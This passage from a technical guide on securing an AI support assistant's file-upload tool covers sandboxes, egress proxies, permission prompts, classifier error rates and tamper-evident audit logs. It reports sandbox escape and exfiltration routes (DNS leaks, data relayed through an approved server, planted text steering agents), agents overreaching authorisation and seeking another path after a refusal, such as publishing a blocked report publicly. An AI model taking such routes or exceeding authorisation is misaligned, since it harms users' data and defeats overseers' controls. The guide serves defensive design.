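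It is better to run the `send_file` server in its own sandbox. If it shares one with Claude Code, the allowlist has to contain every host that either of them needs. Claude Code needs Anthropic's API, which accepted an attacker's uploads in the Cowork case. A separate sandbox can allow one host and limit read access to the log directory and the program's own files.

A remote MCP server runs on someone else's computer, so the company can't sandbox it. The company can only limit what the harness sends to the server.

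### Docker Sandboxes, Codex and Landlock

Docker Sandboxes have a similar gap, although they isolate agents more strongly. Docker's *Isolation layers* says each agent runs in a microVM, a small virtual machine with its own Linux kernel. Commands in a bubblewrap sandbox share the host computer's kernel, so a flaw in that kernel could let them escape. A program in a microVM would also have to break through the virtual machine. But local MCP servers that a user registers through Docker's MCP gateway run on the host, outside the microVM, so `send_file` could again be beyond the sandbox's limits.

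A proxy on the host checks all outgoing TCP connections from programs inside the microVM. DNS lookups go to a resolver that applies the same policy. UDP, which could also carry data out, is off by default.

File access depends on how the user shares the project. Normally the agent can read and change the current directory. In clone mode, it works on a copy and can't change the original. Docker warns that the agent can still read everything in the project, including .env files that Git ignores, so clone mode doesn't prevent leaks. A log uploader needs only the log directory, so the user can share just that. Hard links bypass Docker's policy, as they do the path check in `send_file`.

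OpenAI's Codex has had a stricter network default. In 2025, OpenAI's documentation described a cloud agent with no internet access while it worked, although setup scripts could go online first to install software. The local version also blocked network access by default. Cloud users could allow selected domains and limit requests to the HTTP methods GET, HEAD and OPTIONS. The method limit stops ordinary uploads, including the one the support assistant has to make. GET requests can still leak data, so users also need a narrow domain list.

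Landlock, a Linux kernel feature, lets a program give up some of its own access rights. Before accepting its first call, `send_file` could use Landlock to restrict itself to reading the log directory. Neither the tool nor any program it starts could lift that restriction afterwards, and setting it up doesn't require administrator rights.

A tool that applies Landlock to itself combines a limit in its own code with enforcement outside it. Because the kernel enforces the restriction, a bug in the tool's path check can't expose the configuration file. But a dishonest author can leave the restriction out. The company can guard against that with a small launcher that applies Landlock and then starts the tool. Landlock's network rules, which Linux has supported since version 6.7, cover TCP ports but not hosts. A tool limited to port 443 can still reach any HTTPS server, so it also needs a proxy.

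### What a proxy gains by decrypting traffic

At the start of an HTTPS connection, the client normally sends the host name unencrypted. A proxy that doesn't decrypt traffic can check this name and the IP address, but it can't read the path, the API key or the file. *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox* (Tuttle, 2026) describes a firewall of this kind at the cloud company Vercel. The firewall runs on the host machine, outside the microVM, so the code it restricts can't turn it off.

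Vercel's *Sandbox firewall* warns that the unencrypted hostname may differ from the one inside the encrypted request. Some servers accept the mismatch, so the data can reach a different site on the same infrastructure. Anthropic gives a similar warning about Claude Code's proxy.

A decrypting proxy answers the client itself, using a certificate it has issued for the vendor's host. It reads the request, applies its rules and opens a new encrypted connection to the vendor. Programs in the sandbox have to accept the proxy's certificates, so Vercel creates a certificate authority for each sandbox and adds it to the system's trusted list.

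The company could then set two rules for uploads.vendor.example:

1. If the request is a POST and its path is /cases/ followed only by digits, set the company's upload credential and send the request on.
2. Answer every other request with an error.

The first rule limits requests to one account as well as one host, because the proxy replaces any key the tool supplied. It also keeps the credential out of the sandbox, so a malicious tool can't steal it. The second rule is easy to forget, but without it the tool could still reach the rest of the vendor's service, because Vercel's design sends requests that match no rule to the allowed host unchanged.

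The proxy still can't check whether case 4711 is the one the user meant. Vercel can forward requests to a proxy the company has written, and that proxy could look up the case, but the company would then have to maintain part of the tool's logic in two places.

A proxy that decrypts traffic is another component the company has to trust, because it has the contents of every upload it decrypts and often the credentials too. Docker's host-side proxy adds API keys to requests so that the agent never holds them. According to PCQuest's *AI API keys at risk*, a flaw in Docker Sandboxes from version 0.43.0 could expose keys to unauthorised destinations after a change to a third-party agent kit, without new approval from the developer. The keys could leak even if no program escaped from the microVM. The flaw affected 13 service integrations, including those for OpenAI, Anthropic and GitHub. Docker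 fixed it in version 0.55.0, released on 30 November 2026.

Some uploads also stop working. Claude Code can give commands a placeholder instead of an Amazon credential, and its proxy then re-signs each request with the real one. The proxy can't re-sign streaming uploads or presigned URLs, which are both common ways to send large files. Claude Code's decryption is experimental and doesn't filter content, so a company that wants to inspect uploads has to supply its own proxy. That proxy must also enforce the destination allowlist, because Claude Code's domain lists no longer apply to traffic sent there.

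For `send_file`, decryption is probably worth the trouble if the vendor uses one host for all its customers. If each customer has its own host name, checking the name may be enough, and the company avoids running a component that can read every upload.

### Two failures of outside enforcement

In March 2026, the security company BeyondTrust described a leak in Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore Code Interpreter, a service that runs code for agents. Its "sandbox mode" restricted network connections but allowed DNS lookups, which code could use to send data out. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Flaw in AWS Bedrock Code Interpreter Raises Alarms*, the environment still reported network access as off. The possible damage depended on the service's cloud permissions, and the default role in Amazon's starter toolkit could read every storage bucket in the account.

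BeyondTrust reported the problem in September 2025. According to The Hacker News' *AI Flaws in Amazon Bedrock, LangSmith, and SGLang Enable Data Exfiltration* (2026), Amazon considered the behaviour intended and advised customers to use a mode in which they control the network, along with a DNS firewall. Amazon issued no patch but changed its documentation to mention DNS. Customers needed that information to decide whether to give the service private data, even if it worked as intended.

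The same problem can arise in other sandboxes. E2B's manual, *Internet access*, warns that allowing a public DNS server opens a gap. Vercel's firewall leaves DNS unrestricted if a policy allows address ranges but no domains. A perimeter control can close this path. Docker applies its network policy to DNS lookups, and Claude Code's proxy makes the lookups itself. Infosecurity Magazine quotes Ram Varadarajan, head of the security company Acalvio, as concluding that perimeter controls are "architecturally insufficient" for agents that run code, but the Amazon case doesn't show that.

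The flaw in Vercel Sandbox looks harder to fix. *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* (Smalley, 2026) reported in October that the security start-up AIR had found a way to make an approved server pass data to an unapproved one by exploiting certificate validation. The sandbox never contacted the unapproved server, so its filter had no forbidden connection to block.

Vercel's response is known only through AIR, whose co-founder Niv Hoffman said Vercel needed time to find a patch and didn't yet know how it would work. Vercel did not immediately reply to Smalley's request for comment. AIR had found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw but couldn't rule it out. About six weeks earlier, Vercel had closed a bug bounty with a million-dollar reward pool that covered attacks on the firewall.

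In August, Tuttle had warned that untrusted code needs only one network path that the security model failed to account for. Lampson had the same worry about confinement, and both cases support it. A shorter destination allowlist helps with the kind of flaw AIR found because it leaves fewer approved servers that could pass data on.

These failures matter most when the sandbox runs code that a model has written or an attacker has influenced. The redesigned `send_log` gives the model no way to run code, so an attacker would need to alter the tool or find a bug that lets them run their own code before using either path. Restricting what the tool accepts reduces the number of attacks the sandbox has to withstand.

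### Dividing the checks for `send_file`

The tool should enforce checks that depend on the meaning of an upload, because it has the file and can query the vendor about the case. Limits that must hold even when the tool is wrong belong outside it.

| Check | Where it belongs | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The file is an ordinary log of a permitted size | Tool | It has the open file |
| The case is open and belongs to the company | Tool | It can ask the vendor |
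| The log contains no known passwords | Tool | It has the contents before encryption |
| The assistant may use this tool | Harness | It receives every call |
| The process can read only the log directory | Sandbox, and also the tool | The limit must survive a bug in the path check |
| The process can contact only the vendor's host | Egress proxy, and also the tool | The limit must survive a dishonest tool |
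| The upload uses the company's credential | Decrypting proxy if there is one, otherwise the tool | The tool then never holds the credential |

If all the limits outside the tool work, including the proxy's control of the credential, a malicious `send_file` can't read the database configuration or upload to a stranger's account, but it can still upload logs that nobody asked it to send.

The directory and host checks run both inside and outside the tool because the tool can return a clear error for the assistant to pass on to the user, while the outside checks catch what the tool misses. If the tool approves a destination and the proxy refuses it, an administrator should investigate, since either the two allowlists differ or the tool is trying to send data somewhere it shouldn't.

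## Does asking the user before each transmission work?

Asking the user before every action works badly, because people who see many prompts soon approve nearly all of them. It probably works better to ask rarely and show the details of the upload, though there is less evidence for this.

The argument for asking is that only the user knows whether they meant to send this file to this recipient. Suppose the user wants the checkout log to go to case 4711, but the assistant picks the search log, or picks case 4117, which the company opened about a different fault. Both logs are in the approved directory and both cases belong to the company, so the allowlists and the account check permit the upload, and only someone who remembers the request can spot the mistake. Somebody also has to decide the exceptions that strict data-flow rules leave open, such as a summary of a customer's complaint that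 the vendor needs.

### Anthropic's study of permission prompts

In its manual mode, Claude Code asks the user before it runs commands or changes files. This usually leads to approval fatigue, where people who have seen enough prompts stop looking closely at what they approve. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reported that users accept 93 per cent of prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported 97 per cent.

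A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because if one command in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect reviewer still approves 99.9 per cent of commands. The August post has better evidence from a controlled study. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what they understood to be a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text of the prompt changed, so nothing dangerous ran. Anthropic then gave the same commands to auto mode, in which a classifier (a second model) decides whether a call may run, instead of the user.

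The post gives the totals and the disagreements, and the other cells follow by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 (89.0%) | 116 | 1,053 |

Letting testers veto commands that the classifier allowed would have raised the number of blocked commands only from 937 to 943. The testers caught 15 per cent of the commands that the classifier caught but only 5 per cent of those it missed, so the missed commands seem to have been harder for people to catch too.

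Testers blocked about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, but part of the decline could arise because testers who click quickly are more likely to reach 50 prompts.

The study's weaknesses could bias its result in either direction. The testers had no code or customers of their own to protect, and some may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do harm, so developers at work might catch more. But people are often more careful when they know they're being evaluated. The testers judged all kinds of commands, many of which take expertise to read, while a user of `send_file` mainly has to remember which log they asked for. Every scored prompt was dangerous, so a tester who refused everything would have got a perfect score. Anthropic doesn't list the commands or say how many different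 ones it used, and it released the result to justify a new default in its own product. Still, these weaknesses alone are unlikely to explain a gap of 75 percentage points. Willison (2026) accepted in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that constant prompts don't make people safe, but pointed out that the classifier still let 11 per cent through.

### Do other studies agree?

Developers report the same habit. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64 per cent said they often approved at least one kind of action without close review. The most common kind was access to the internet, external APIs or connected tools (36 per cent), which includes uploads. Developers who reviewed the agent's code carefully were about as likely as the rest to approve some actions without close review. Those who knew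 of a security incident or a worrying practice involving agents were more likely to do so (70 per cent against 43), even after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how much people used agents. These are self-reports from a sample that isn't presented as representative, but they suggest that a warning email to staff is unlikely to fix the problem.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study based on interviews and a survey of software practitioners, reports that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or delivery pressure instead of growing trust. A product that treats past approvals as a sign of what the user wants could therefore misread them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging or mishandling files. In 80 of them the user had let the agent act without prompts, and in 31 the user had seen a prompt that didn't explain what the command would do.

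People did much better in one experiment. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and purchases. One group of 34 approved or denied each of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the task. They blocked 59.6 per cent of the overreaching actions and allowed 94.1 per cent of the actions the task required.

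The prompts in this experiment described each action in plain language and named the data, recipient or amount involved. That may have helped, but participants also had reason to stay alert because they saw only 18 prompts, and more than a third of them were overreach. Results also varied a lot by action. About 88 per cent approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, while 35 per cent let the assistant read private messages. The 13.6 per cent in Anthropic's study is therefore not a fixed limit on human review, but it may be close to what a company gets from developers who see dozens of technical prompts a day.

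### How auto mode's classifier decides

Claude Code's auto mode handles a call like this:

1. Tools that only read, and calls that match a narrow rule the user has written, run without the classifier. So do edits to files inside the project.
2. For everything else, including external tools such as `send_file`, Claude Code gives the classifier the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It removes the agent's own prose and all tool results.
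3. The first stage answers yes or no with a single token, under an instruction to err on the side of blocking.
4. If the first stage flags the call, the second stage reasons about the same input and makes the final decision.
5. If the classifier blocks the call, the agent receives the reason and may look for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

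Anthropic removes the agent's prose from the classifier's input so that the agent's arguments can't lead the classifier to a bad decision. Removing tool results keeps out text that a stranger has planted in a web page or a ticket. Both choices suit an upload tool, but they also remove useful evidence. If the user never mentioned case 4711, the classifier can't determine whether the number came from the vendor's own email or from a stranger's ticket. It also never receives the log, so it can't detect a password in it.

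In March, Anthropic reported these error rates:

| Test set | Error | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 ordinary calls by Anthropic's employees | Harmless call blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real cases of overreach | Dangerous call missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic exfiltration attempts | Dangerous call missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage avoids about 810 false alarms in 10,000 calls, but it also clears 39 of the 1,000 exfiltration attempts that the first stage had flagged. Using both stages is sensible for a coding agent that runs hundreds of commands a day. A support assistant might upload only 20 files a week, and the first stage alone, with a false-alarm rate of 8.5 per cent, would raise about two false alarms a week. A company that builds its own classifier for uploads could keep only the first stage and send its alarms to the user.

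The 17 per cent figure rests on 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be from 9 to 30 per cent. According to Anthropic, in most of the misses it examined, the classifier detected the danger but treated something the user had said as consent for more than it covered. If a user told the support assistant to "send the vendor whatever it needs", the classifier could similarly treat that as consent to send a configuration file. Anthropic wrote that auto mode is "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure".

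By August Anthropic had changed the classifier. It is now meant to block exfiltration even when the user requests it, so a user who wants to send such data has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. It also has explicit rules about which data may go where. By default only the current code repository counts as trusted, so an administrator would probably have to add the vendor's host to the list of trusted infrastructure before `send_file` worked reliably. The classifier would then be less likely to block an upload to that host, so the tool still has to check the account itself.

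Anthropic also had Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, test the classifier with synthetic attacks, some involving exfiltration. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, the miss rate fell from 12 to 7 per cent, measured partly on attacks that Anthropic had never seen.

Evidence from real use is weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained serious harm the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. However, users chose their own mode, and a model graded the harm. The gap could also arise solely because the safety systems flag harmless sessions more readily in auto mode.

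### Why a stress test found 81 per cent missed

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) independently tested auto mode in April 2026. They wrote 128 requests whose purpose was clear but whose scope often wasn't, such as a request to cancel "the stale jobs" on a cluster where other people's jobs had similar names. The requests covered four tasks: deleting code branches, cancelling jobs, restarting services and deleting stored files. A fixed rule determined which items each request authorised the agent to touch.

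The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something, and 142 of them went beyond the user's authorisation. Auto mode let 115 of those through, which is 81.0 per cent. Several things separate this figure from Anthropic's 17 per cent:

- Ji and colleagues deliberately put permitted and forbidden targets side by side. Anthropic collected cases that had come up in its employees' ordinary work.
- 51 of the 115 misses were edits to files inside the project, which never reach the classifier. Of the 91 unauthorised actions that did reach it, it missed 64, or 70.3 per cent. It also blocked 22 of the 69 harmless actions it reviewed.
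- A single chore, deleting stored files, produced 78 of the misses. In the other three, auto mode missed 37 of 58 unauthorised actions, or 64 per cent.

The test used one model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and Anthropic has since changed the classifier. Another model judged whether each action was authorised, and a person who checked 50 of its judgements agreed with 44. The test also left out exfiltration and prompt injection, so its 81 per cent figure doesn't estimate how many bad uploads auto mode would miss. Ji and colleagues say their figure doesn't contradict Anthropic's.

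According to both sources, the classifier often can't tell whether a vague request covers a particular action. The user can usually answer that question in a second, which is a good argument for still asking the user when a request is vague, even if a classifier handles the rest.

### What the rates mean for 1,000 dangerous calls

If a reviewer catches a share c of dangerous calls, then out of 1,000 such calls

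1,000 × (1 − c)

still run. Each row applies one study's rate:

| Reviewer and study | Caught | Still run |
|---|---|---|
| People, Anthropic, August | 136 | 864 |
| People after 50 or more prompts, same study | about 50 | about 950 |
| People with plain-language prompts, Yan | 596 | 404 |
| Classifier, August study | 890 | 110 |
| Classifier, real overreach, Anthropic, March | 830 | 170 |
| Classifier, synthetic exfiltration, March | 943 | 57 |
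| Auto mode, ambiguous requests, Ji and colleagues | 190 | 810 |

The miss rates in two of the rows cannot be multiplied to estimate what people and the classifier would miss together. People miss 86.4 per cent and the classifier misses 5.7 per cent of exfiltration attempts, which would give 0.864 × 0.057, or 4.9 per cent. But those people never judged those exfiltration attempts, and nobody knows whether they would have done better or worse on them than on shell commands. The rows also use different versions of the classifier and different definitions of a dangerous call.

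Multiplying the miss rates would also require people and the classifier to fail independently. Only the August study allows a check, because both reviewed the same commands. The classifier missed 116 commands. If the failures had been independent, people would have caught about 16 of these, leaving about 100 that both let through. They actually caught 6, leaving 110.

None of these rates measures how often an agent attempts something dangerous. A company with three dangerous calls a day would draw very different conclusions from the table than one with three a year.

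### A prompt that could inform a decision

A useful prompt has to give the user what they need to compare the upload with their request. For the redesigned `send_log(name, case_id)`, it could look like this:

| Line in the prompt | Example | Where the software gets it |
|---|---|---|
| File | /srv/app/logs/checkout.log | The canonical path of the open file |
| Size | 2.4 MB, 18,200 lines | The copy that the tool will send |
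| Preview | First and last lines, plus 3 lines with possible email addresses | The same copy, after content inspection |
| Recipient | uploads.vendor.example, the company's own account | The tool's configuration |
| Case | 4711, "Checkout timeouts" | The vendor's reply to the tool |
| Reason for asking | You didn't mention this case number | A search of the user's messages |
| Effect | You can't undo this upload | Fixed text |

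The software writes these lines, not the agent, because an agent that has followed planted text could describe any upload as routine diagnostics, and a user in a hurry would probably believe it. Anthropic withholds the agent's prose from its classifier for the same reason. The agent chooses the log and the case number, but the software looks them up and shows what it found in the prompt.

The preview should show lines that the scanner has flagged, which are more useful than a random sample. Nobody will read 18,200 lines, and the first ten may look harmless while line 9,000 contains a password. The harness should show the flagged lines as plain text so that a log line written by a stranger can't imitate a button or a heading. It should send the preview to the user without passing it through the model.

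The last line is there because *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that prompts should show whether the user can recover from an action. A developer can restore a deleted file from a backup but can't erase data from a vendor's logs.

OpenAI uses this kind of prompt in ChatGPT. When its software detects that information from the conversation is about to go to a third party, it either shows the user that information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transfer and tells the agent to try another way. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) says that this happens only in rare cases, because safety training makes the model refuse most attacks. The design is a good model to follow, but OpenAI doesn't report how often users refuse, so its use in ChatGPT doesn't prove that asking them works.

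Some indirect evidence favours showing approvers what an action actually does. In the developer survey, people who inspected the actual code changes were less likely to approve four kinds of risky action. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested the idea with models as approvers. Their system, Caper, first runs each shell command in a sandbox and reports the effects to an approving model. Half of the 204 test tasks called a tool that secretly deleted or overwrote a file, and the other half called a harmless version of the same tool. With only the conversation to go on, the approving model allowed harm in 17.6 per cent of the dangerous tasks and blocked 61.8 per cent of the harmless ones. With the report of effects, these rates fell to 7.8 and 1.0 per cent.

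A weaker approving model benefited less from the report. Its false blocks fell from 53.9 to 4.9 per cent, but harm rose from 25.5 to 33.3 per cent. Good information may not make a poor reviewer reliable, and a tired user may be a poor reviewer. An upload needs no trial run, because the bytes and the recipient are available to the software before it sends anything.

### Binding the approval to one upload

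An approval should cover exactly what the user saw. Logs make this awkward because they keep growing, so the file will often have changed by the time the user clicks. A private copy solves the problem, and it also closes the gap between check and use:

1. The tool opens the log, copies it to a place that the agent can't write to, and computes a cryptographic hash of the copy, a short value that changes if any byte changes.
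2. The harness builds the prompt from that copy and from the destination the tool has looked up.
3. If the user approves, the harness stores the hash, host, account and case number, with a time limit of perhaps ten minutes.
4. The tool sends the copy only if all these values still match. It then deletes the approval, so a second upload needs a new one.

If the company doesn't trust the tool's author, the harness has to make the copy and compute the hash itself. Otherwise, the tool could show the user one file and send another.

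A refusal, unlike an approval, should apply to more than one call. According to *Let the Agent Do It?*, agents look for another path after a user denies a request. Anthropic describes a case in which an upload to an internal drive failed and Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode blocked the attempt. If the user refuses to send checkout.log, the harness should keep that file from every tool that can send data until the user says otherwise.

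### When to ask

The support assistant's policy requires approval for every upload, which is reasonable at a few uploads a week. At 50 a day, approval would become the kind of routine that the testers in Anthropic's study clicked through, and the company would need to ask less often.

Fixed rules can handle the clear cases. The tool refuses a file outside the log directory without asking, because a prompt would only let the user approve it by mistake. If the user named both the log and the case in their own message, the tool can send the file without asking again. Letting the user pick the log and the case from a list is even simpler, because the selection serves as approval and the model can't pick the wrong one. The tool then asks only when the user didn't name the case, the file is far larger than usual, the scanner found possible personal data, or the message includes text from a customer's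 ticket.

### "Always allow"

Most prompts that appear often eventually get an "always allow" button, and people use it. By June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that allows some shell commands. Anthropic counts 5 per cent who allow any command, and another 43 per cent with rules for interpreters such as Python, which are nearly as permissive because an interpreter can run anything. Auto mode now ignores these broad rules while it is active. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

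For `send_file(path, url)`, an unrestricted "always allow" would let the agent send any file to any address without asking, though the user may have been thinking of one log. GitHub's Copilot CLI and OpenAI's Codex separate approval for a single action from approval for a session or longer, which helps a little. A better rule for uploads would specify the log, the case and an end date, such as checkout.log to case 4711 until Friday. It should stop applying if the scanner flags the file.

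Rules that people write in advance can also fail to block overreach. In one of Yan's groups, 35 participants chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which only postponed the decision. This group blocked 39.6 per cent of the overreach, against 59.6 per cent in the group asked to approve every action. When a prompt appeared, the rule-writing group approved the overreach 67 per cent of the time, against 40 per cent in the other group. The experiment doesn't establish why, and some participants joined the rule-writing group after random assignment had ended. Perhaps people who have written rules expect the rules to protect them. The "never" rules worked as intended, blocking 31 actions without any further decision from participants.

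### Runs with nobody watching

Many agents run at night or in automated jobs, with nobody there to answer a prompt. The harness then has to treat an unanswered prompt as a refusal. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive Claude Code sessions on every plan started in auto mode by November 2026, while runs started through its non-interactive command or developer kit began in manual mode. If an unattended run uses auto mode and the classifier keeps blocking it, Claude Code ends the process because there is no user to ask.

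An administrator can approve a regular job in advance, so that it doesn't depend on a model's judgement each time it runs. For example, if the assistant sends the previous day's checkout log to the same case every night, the tool's configuration can permit one file name pattern, one case and one upload a day until the case closes.

Any other upload can wait. The tool keeps the copy of the log, continues with work that doesn't depend on the upload, and shows the prompt when the user returns. It should stop once a few requests are waiting and report that it is stuck, because a user who returns to 40 prompts will probably approve them all.

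## What should the audit log record, and who reads it?

Software can monitor the audit log for `send_file` and stop a session while a leak is in progress. After a leak, an investigator can use the log to work out which files the agent sent and who received them. An auditor can check that each upload followed the company's policy, even when there has been no incident.

Software can stop a leak only if it receives log entries within seconds. An investigator needs the exact file and recipient, and an auditor needs to know which rule allowed each upload and who approved it. An entry with only a time and "upload succeeded" helps an operator check that the tool works, but it is useless for stopping leaks, investigating them or auditing uploads.

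### One upload, two entries

When the assistant uploads the checkout log to case 4711, the log should contain:

| Field | Example | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Time, session and call number | 09:41:07, session 83, call 17 | Puts the calls of one task in order |
| User | m.keller | Identifies whose task it was |
| Versions of the model, harness and tool | `send_file` 2.3.1, and so on | Links the upload to a known bug or a changed tool |
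| Requested path | /srv/app/logs/latest.log | Shows what the model asked for |
| Canonical path | /srv/app/logs/checkout.log | Identifies the file the tool opened |
| Size and keyed hash of the contents | 2.4 MB, 64 characters | Lets the company recognise a copy later |
| Requested destination | uploads.vendor.example, case 4711 | Shows where the model wanted to send it |
| Rule applied | "Logs to our own cases", policy version 12 | Explains why the software allowed the call |
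| Approver | m.keller, by prompt, 09:40:52 | Shows who agreed, and when |
| Final destination | The host, its IP address and the company's account | Identifies the actual recipient |
| Result | Accepted, 2.4 MB sent, receipt number | Confirms what the vendor received |

The log should record both the requested path and the path it resolved to, because `latest.log` is a link and may point to a different file tomorrow. `send_file` doesn't follow redirects, so its requested and final destinations should match. If a tool does follow redirects, the two may differ, and the final destination shows where the file went.

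The last two rows belong in a second entry. The software writes the first entry after the call passes every check but before any data leaves, and the second after the vendor responds. If it wrote only the second, a crash during an upload could leave no record of data already sent. A first entry without a second means the vendor may have received some or all of the file, and the company should assume it did. If the software can't write the first entry, it should refuse the upload. A fault in the log then stops uploads too, but a support case can usually wait an hour.

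The log also needs to record each refused call and the rule that stopped it. Otherwise, it would have been empty when the allowlist stopped the agent in the Silent Egress experiment, and users would have had little to report because the agent's final answers looked harmless. Most refused calls in ordinary use are probably innocent, such as a request for a file in /var/log, but a refusal can also be the first sign that an agent is following planted text.

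The harness should write these entries, with the tool supplying details that only it has, such as the canonical path. The egress proxy should keep its own log. If the harness recorded an upload of 2.4 MB and the proxy counted 5 MB, the tool also sent something else. Encryption and headers add a little to every upload, so the comparison should allow for small differences.

### The log as a second store of secrets

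Storing a full copy of every upload in the audit log would expose any passwords in uploaded application logs to more people, though it would make investigations easier. The audit log should record only the host and case number from each URL, because the rest of the address can contain credentials or private data.

The log can record a hash of a file instead of its contents. If the file later turns up on a public website, the company can hash that copy and look for the same value in the log, but this works only if the copy is exact.

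Anyone can compute an ordinary hash, so a thief who has the audit log can hash guesses at a file's contents and see which one matches. If the file contains only an eight-digit customer number, there are 10⁸ possibilities, and trying them all takes ten seconds at ten million guesses a second. Nobody could guess 18,200 lines of a checkout log this way. But a one-line error report may follow a known template in which only the customer's name varies, and the thief could quickly try every name in a customer list.

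A keyed hash prevents this by mixing in a secret key k:

t = HMAC(k, file)

HMAC is a standard method for computing a hash of a file with a secret key. Without the key, someone who steals the log can't test guesses about what a file contained. The company should keep the key away from both the log and the agent, perhaps in a small service that reports whether a given file matches a log entry. That service needs a limit on the number of queries, or a dishonest employee could use it to test guesses.

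Using a new key each month also helps with deletion. Once the company destroys an old key, nobody can use the hashes made with it to guess the original values, even if the hashes remain in a forgotten backup.

The remaining fields still identify employees, cases and sometimes customers, so the company shouldn't keep them forever. But leaks can take months to discover, and by then the relevant entries would be gone from a 30-day log. A reasonable compromise is to keep the entries for a year, but any preview lines from confirmation prompts for only a month.

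### What a hash chain reveals

An intruder who has sent out a file has an obvious reason to edit the log, and so does an employee who approved the wrong upload. A hash chain makes many such edits visible by giving each record a hash that also covers the previous hash:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ rᵢ)

H is a cryptographic hash function, rᵢ is record number i, the symbol ‖ joins two pieces of data end to end, and h₀ is a fixed starting value. With three records, the chain looks like this:

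| Record | Contents | Hash |
|---|---|---|
| r₁ | Refused: /srv/app/config/database.yml | h₁ = H(h₀ ‖ r₁) |
| r₂ | Sent: checkout.log to case 4711 | h₂ = H(h₁ ‖ r₂) |
| r₃ | Sent: search.log to case 4711 | h₃ = H(h₂ ‖ r₃) |

If someone changes r₂ to name a different file, a checker who recomputes h₂ gets a value that differs from the stored one. If that person also replaces h₂, the check fails at h₃ instead, because h₃ was computed from the old h₂.

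But the chain contains no secret, so anyone who can write to the log can change r₂ and recompute h₂ and h₃ to produce a consistent chain. Deleting r₃ from the end is even easier, because r₁ and r₂ form a valid chain by themselves. To detect either change, the company has to keep a copy of h₃, the head of the chain, on a machine that the person editing the log can't reach.

| Change to the log | Chain alone | Chain with h₃ stored elsewhere |
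|---|---|---|
| Edit r₂ and leave the hashes | Detected | Detected |
| Remove r₂ and h₂ | Detected | Detected |
| Remove r₃ and h₃ | Missed | Detected |
| Edit r₂ and recompute h₂ and h₃ | Missed | Detected |

A stored head covers only the records written before it was copied. If the company copies the head once an hour, an intruder can rewrite up to an hour of records without detection.

Someone also has to check the log for tampering. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) assumes that the log server may be dishonest. The server must issue a signed commitment to the whole log after every new event, and the systems that submit events pass these commitments on to auditors immediately. If the server can predict that nobody will check a commitment, it can change the events behind it without being detected. It can also show different versions of the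 history to different auditors, so the auditors have to compare the commitments they received.

Crosby and Wallach's main contribution is a tree of hashes that reduces the data these checks need. To prove that one event belongs to a log of 80 million, a hash chain might need 800 MB of data, while the tree needs about 3 KB. A small company can do without the tree. At 20 uploads a week and two entries each, `send_file` produces about 2,080 entries a year, and at 32 bytes each their hashes take up 67 KB. Crosby and Wallach consider chains feasible when volumes are low.

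Their tree also lets a server delete selected old events and prove that it deleted nothing else. With a simple chain, the company can start a new chain each month and delete each one when its retention period ends.

### If someone takes over the logging machine

Schneier and Kelsey (1999), in *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics*, presented a cheap way to protect the entries a machine wrote before an attacker captured it. The conference version, *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, describes how it works. The machine starts with a secret key A₀ that it shares with a trusted computer. For each entry, it computes a keyed hash of the chain's current value, replaces the key with

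Aⱼ₊₁ = H(Aⱼ)

and destroys the old key. An attacker who takes over gets the current key but can't run H backwards, so they can't forge a keyed hash for an earlier entry. The trusted computer still has A₀ and can calculate every key. The machine also encrypts each entry with a key that depends on the entry's type, so the trusted computer can let someone read the refusals, for example, without letting them read anything else or change anything.

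Schneier and Kelsey acknowledge that after the takeover, the attacker controls what the machine logs, and that cryptography can reveal a deletion but can't prevent it. Preventing deletion takes something like a write-once disk or a paper printout. They say the problem disappears if the machine has a fast, reliable connection to the trusted computer, because it can send each entry there as it writes it. The support assistant needs a connection to upload anything, so sending every entry straight to a separate log server is the better choice. Evolving keys make more sense for an agent on a laptop that is often offline.

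The scheme may also miss entries deleted from the end of the log. Schneier and Kelsey expected the trusted computer to notice deletions the next time the two machines communicated. Ma and Tsudik, in *A New Approach to Secure Logging*, objected that it can't notice missing entries at the end unless it knows how many there should be. An intruder most wants to remove these entries, since they cover the minutes before the break-in. The objection seems right, because deleting an afternoon's entries from the end leaves the same log as an afternoon when nobody used the tool.

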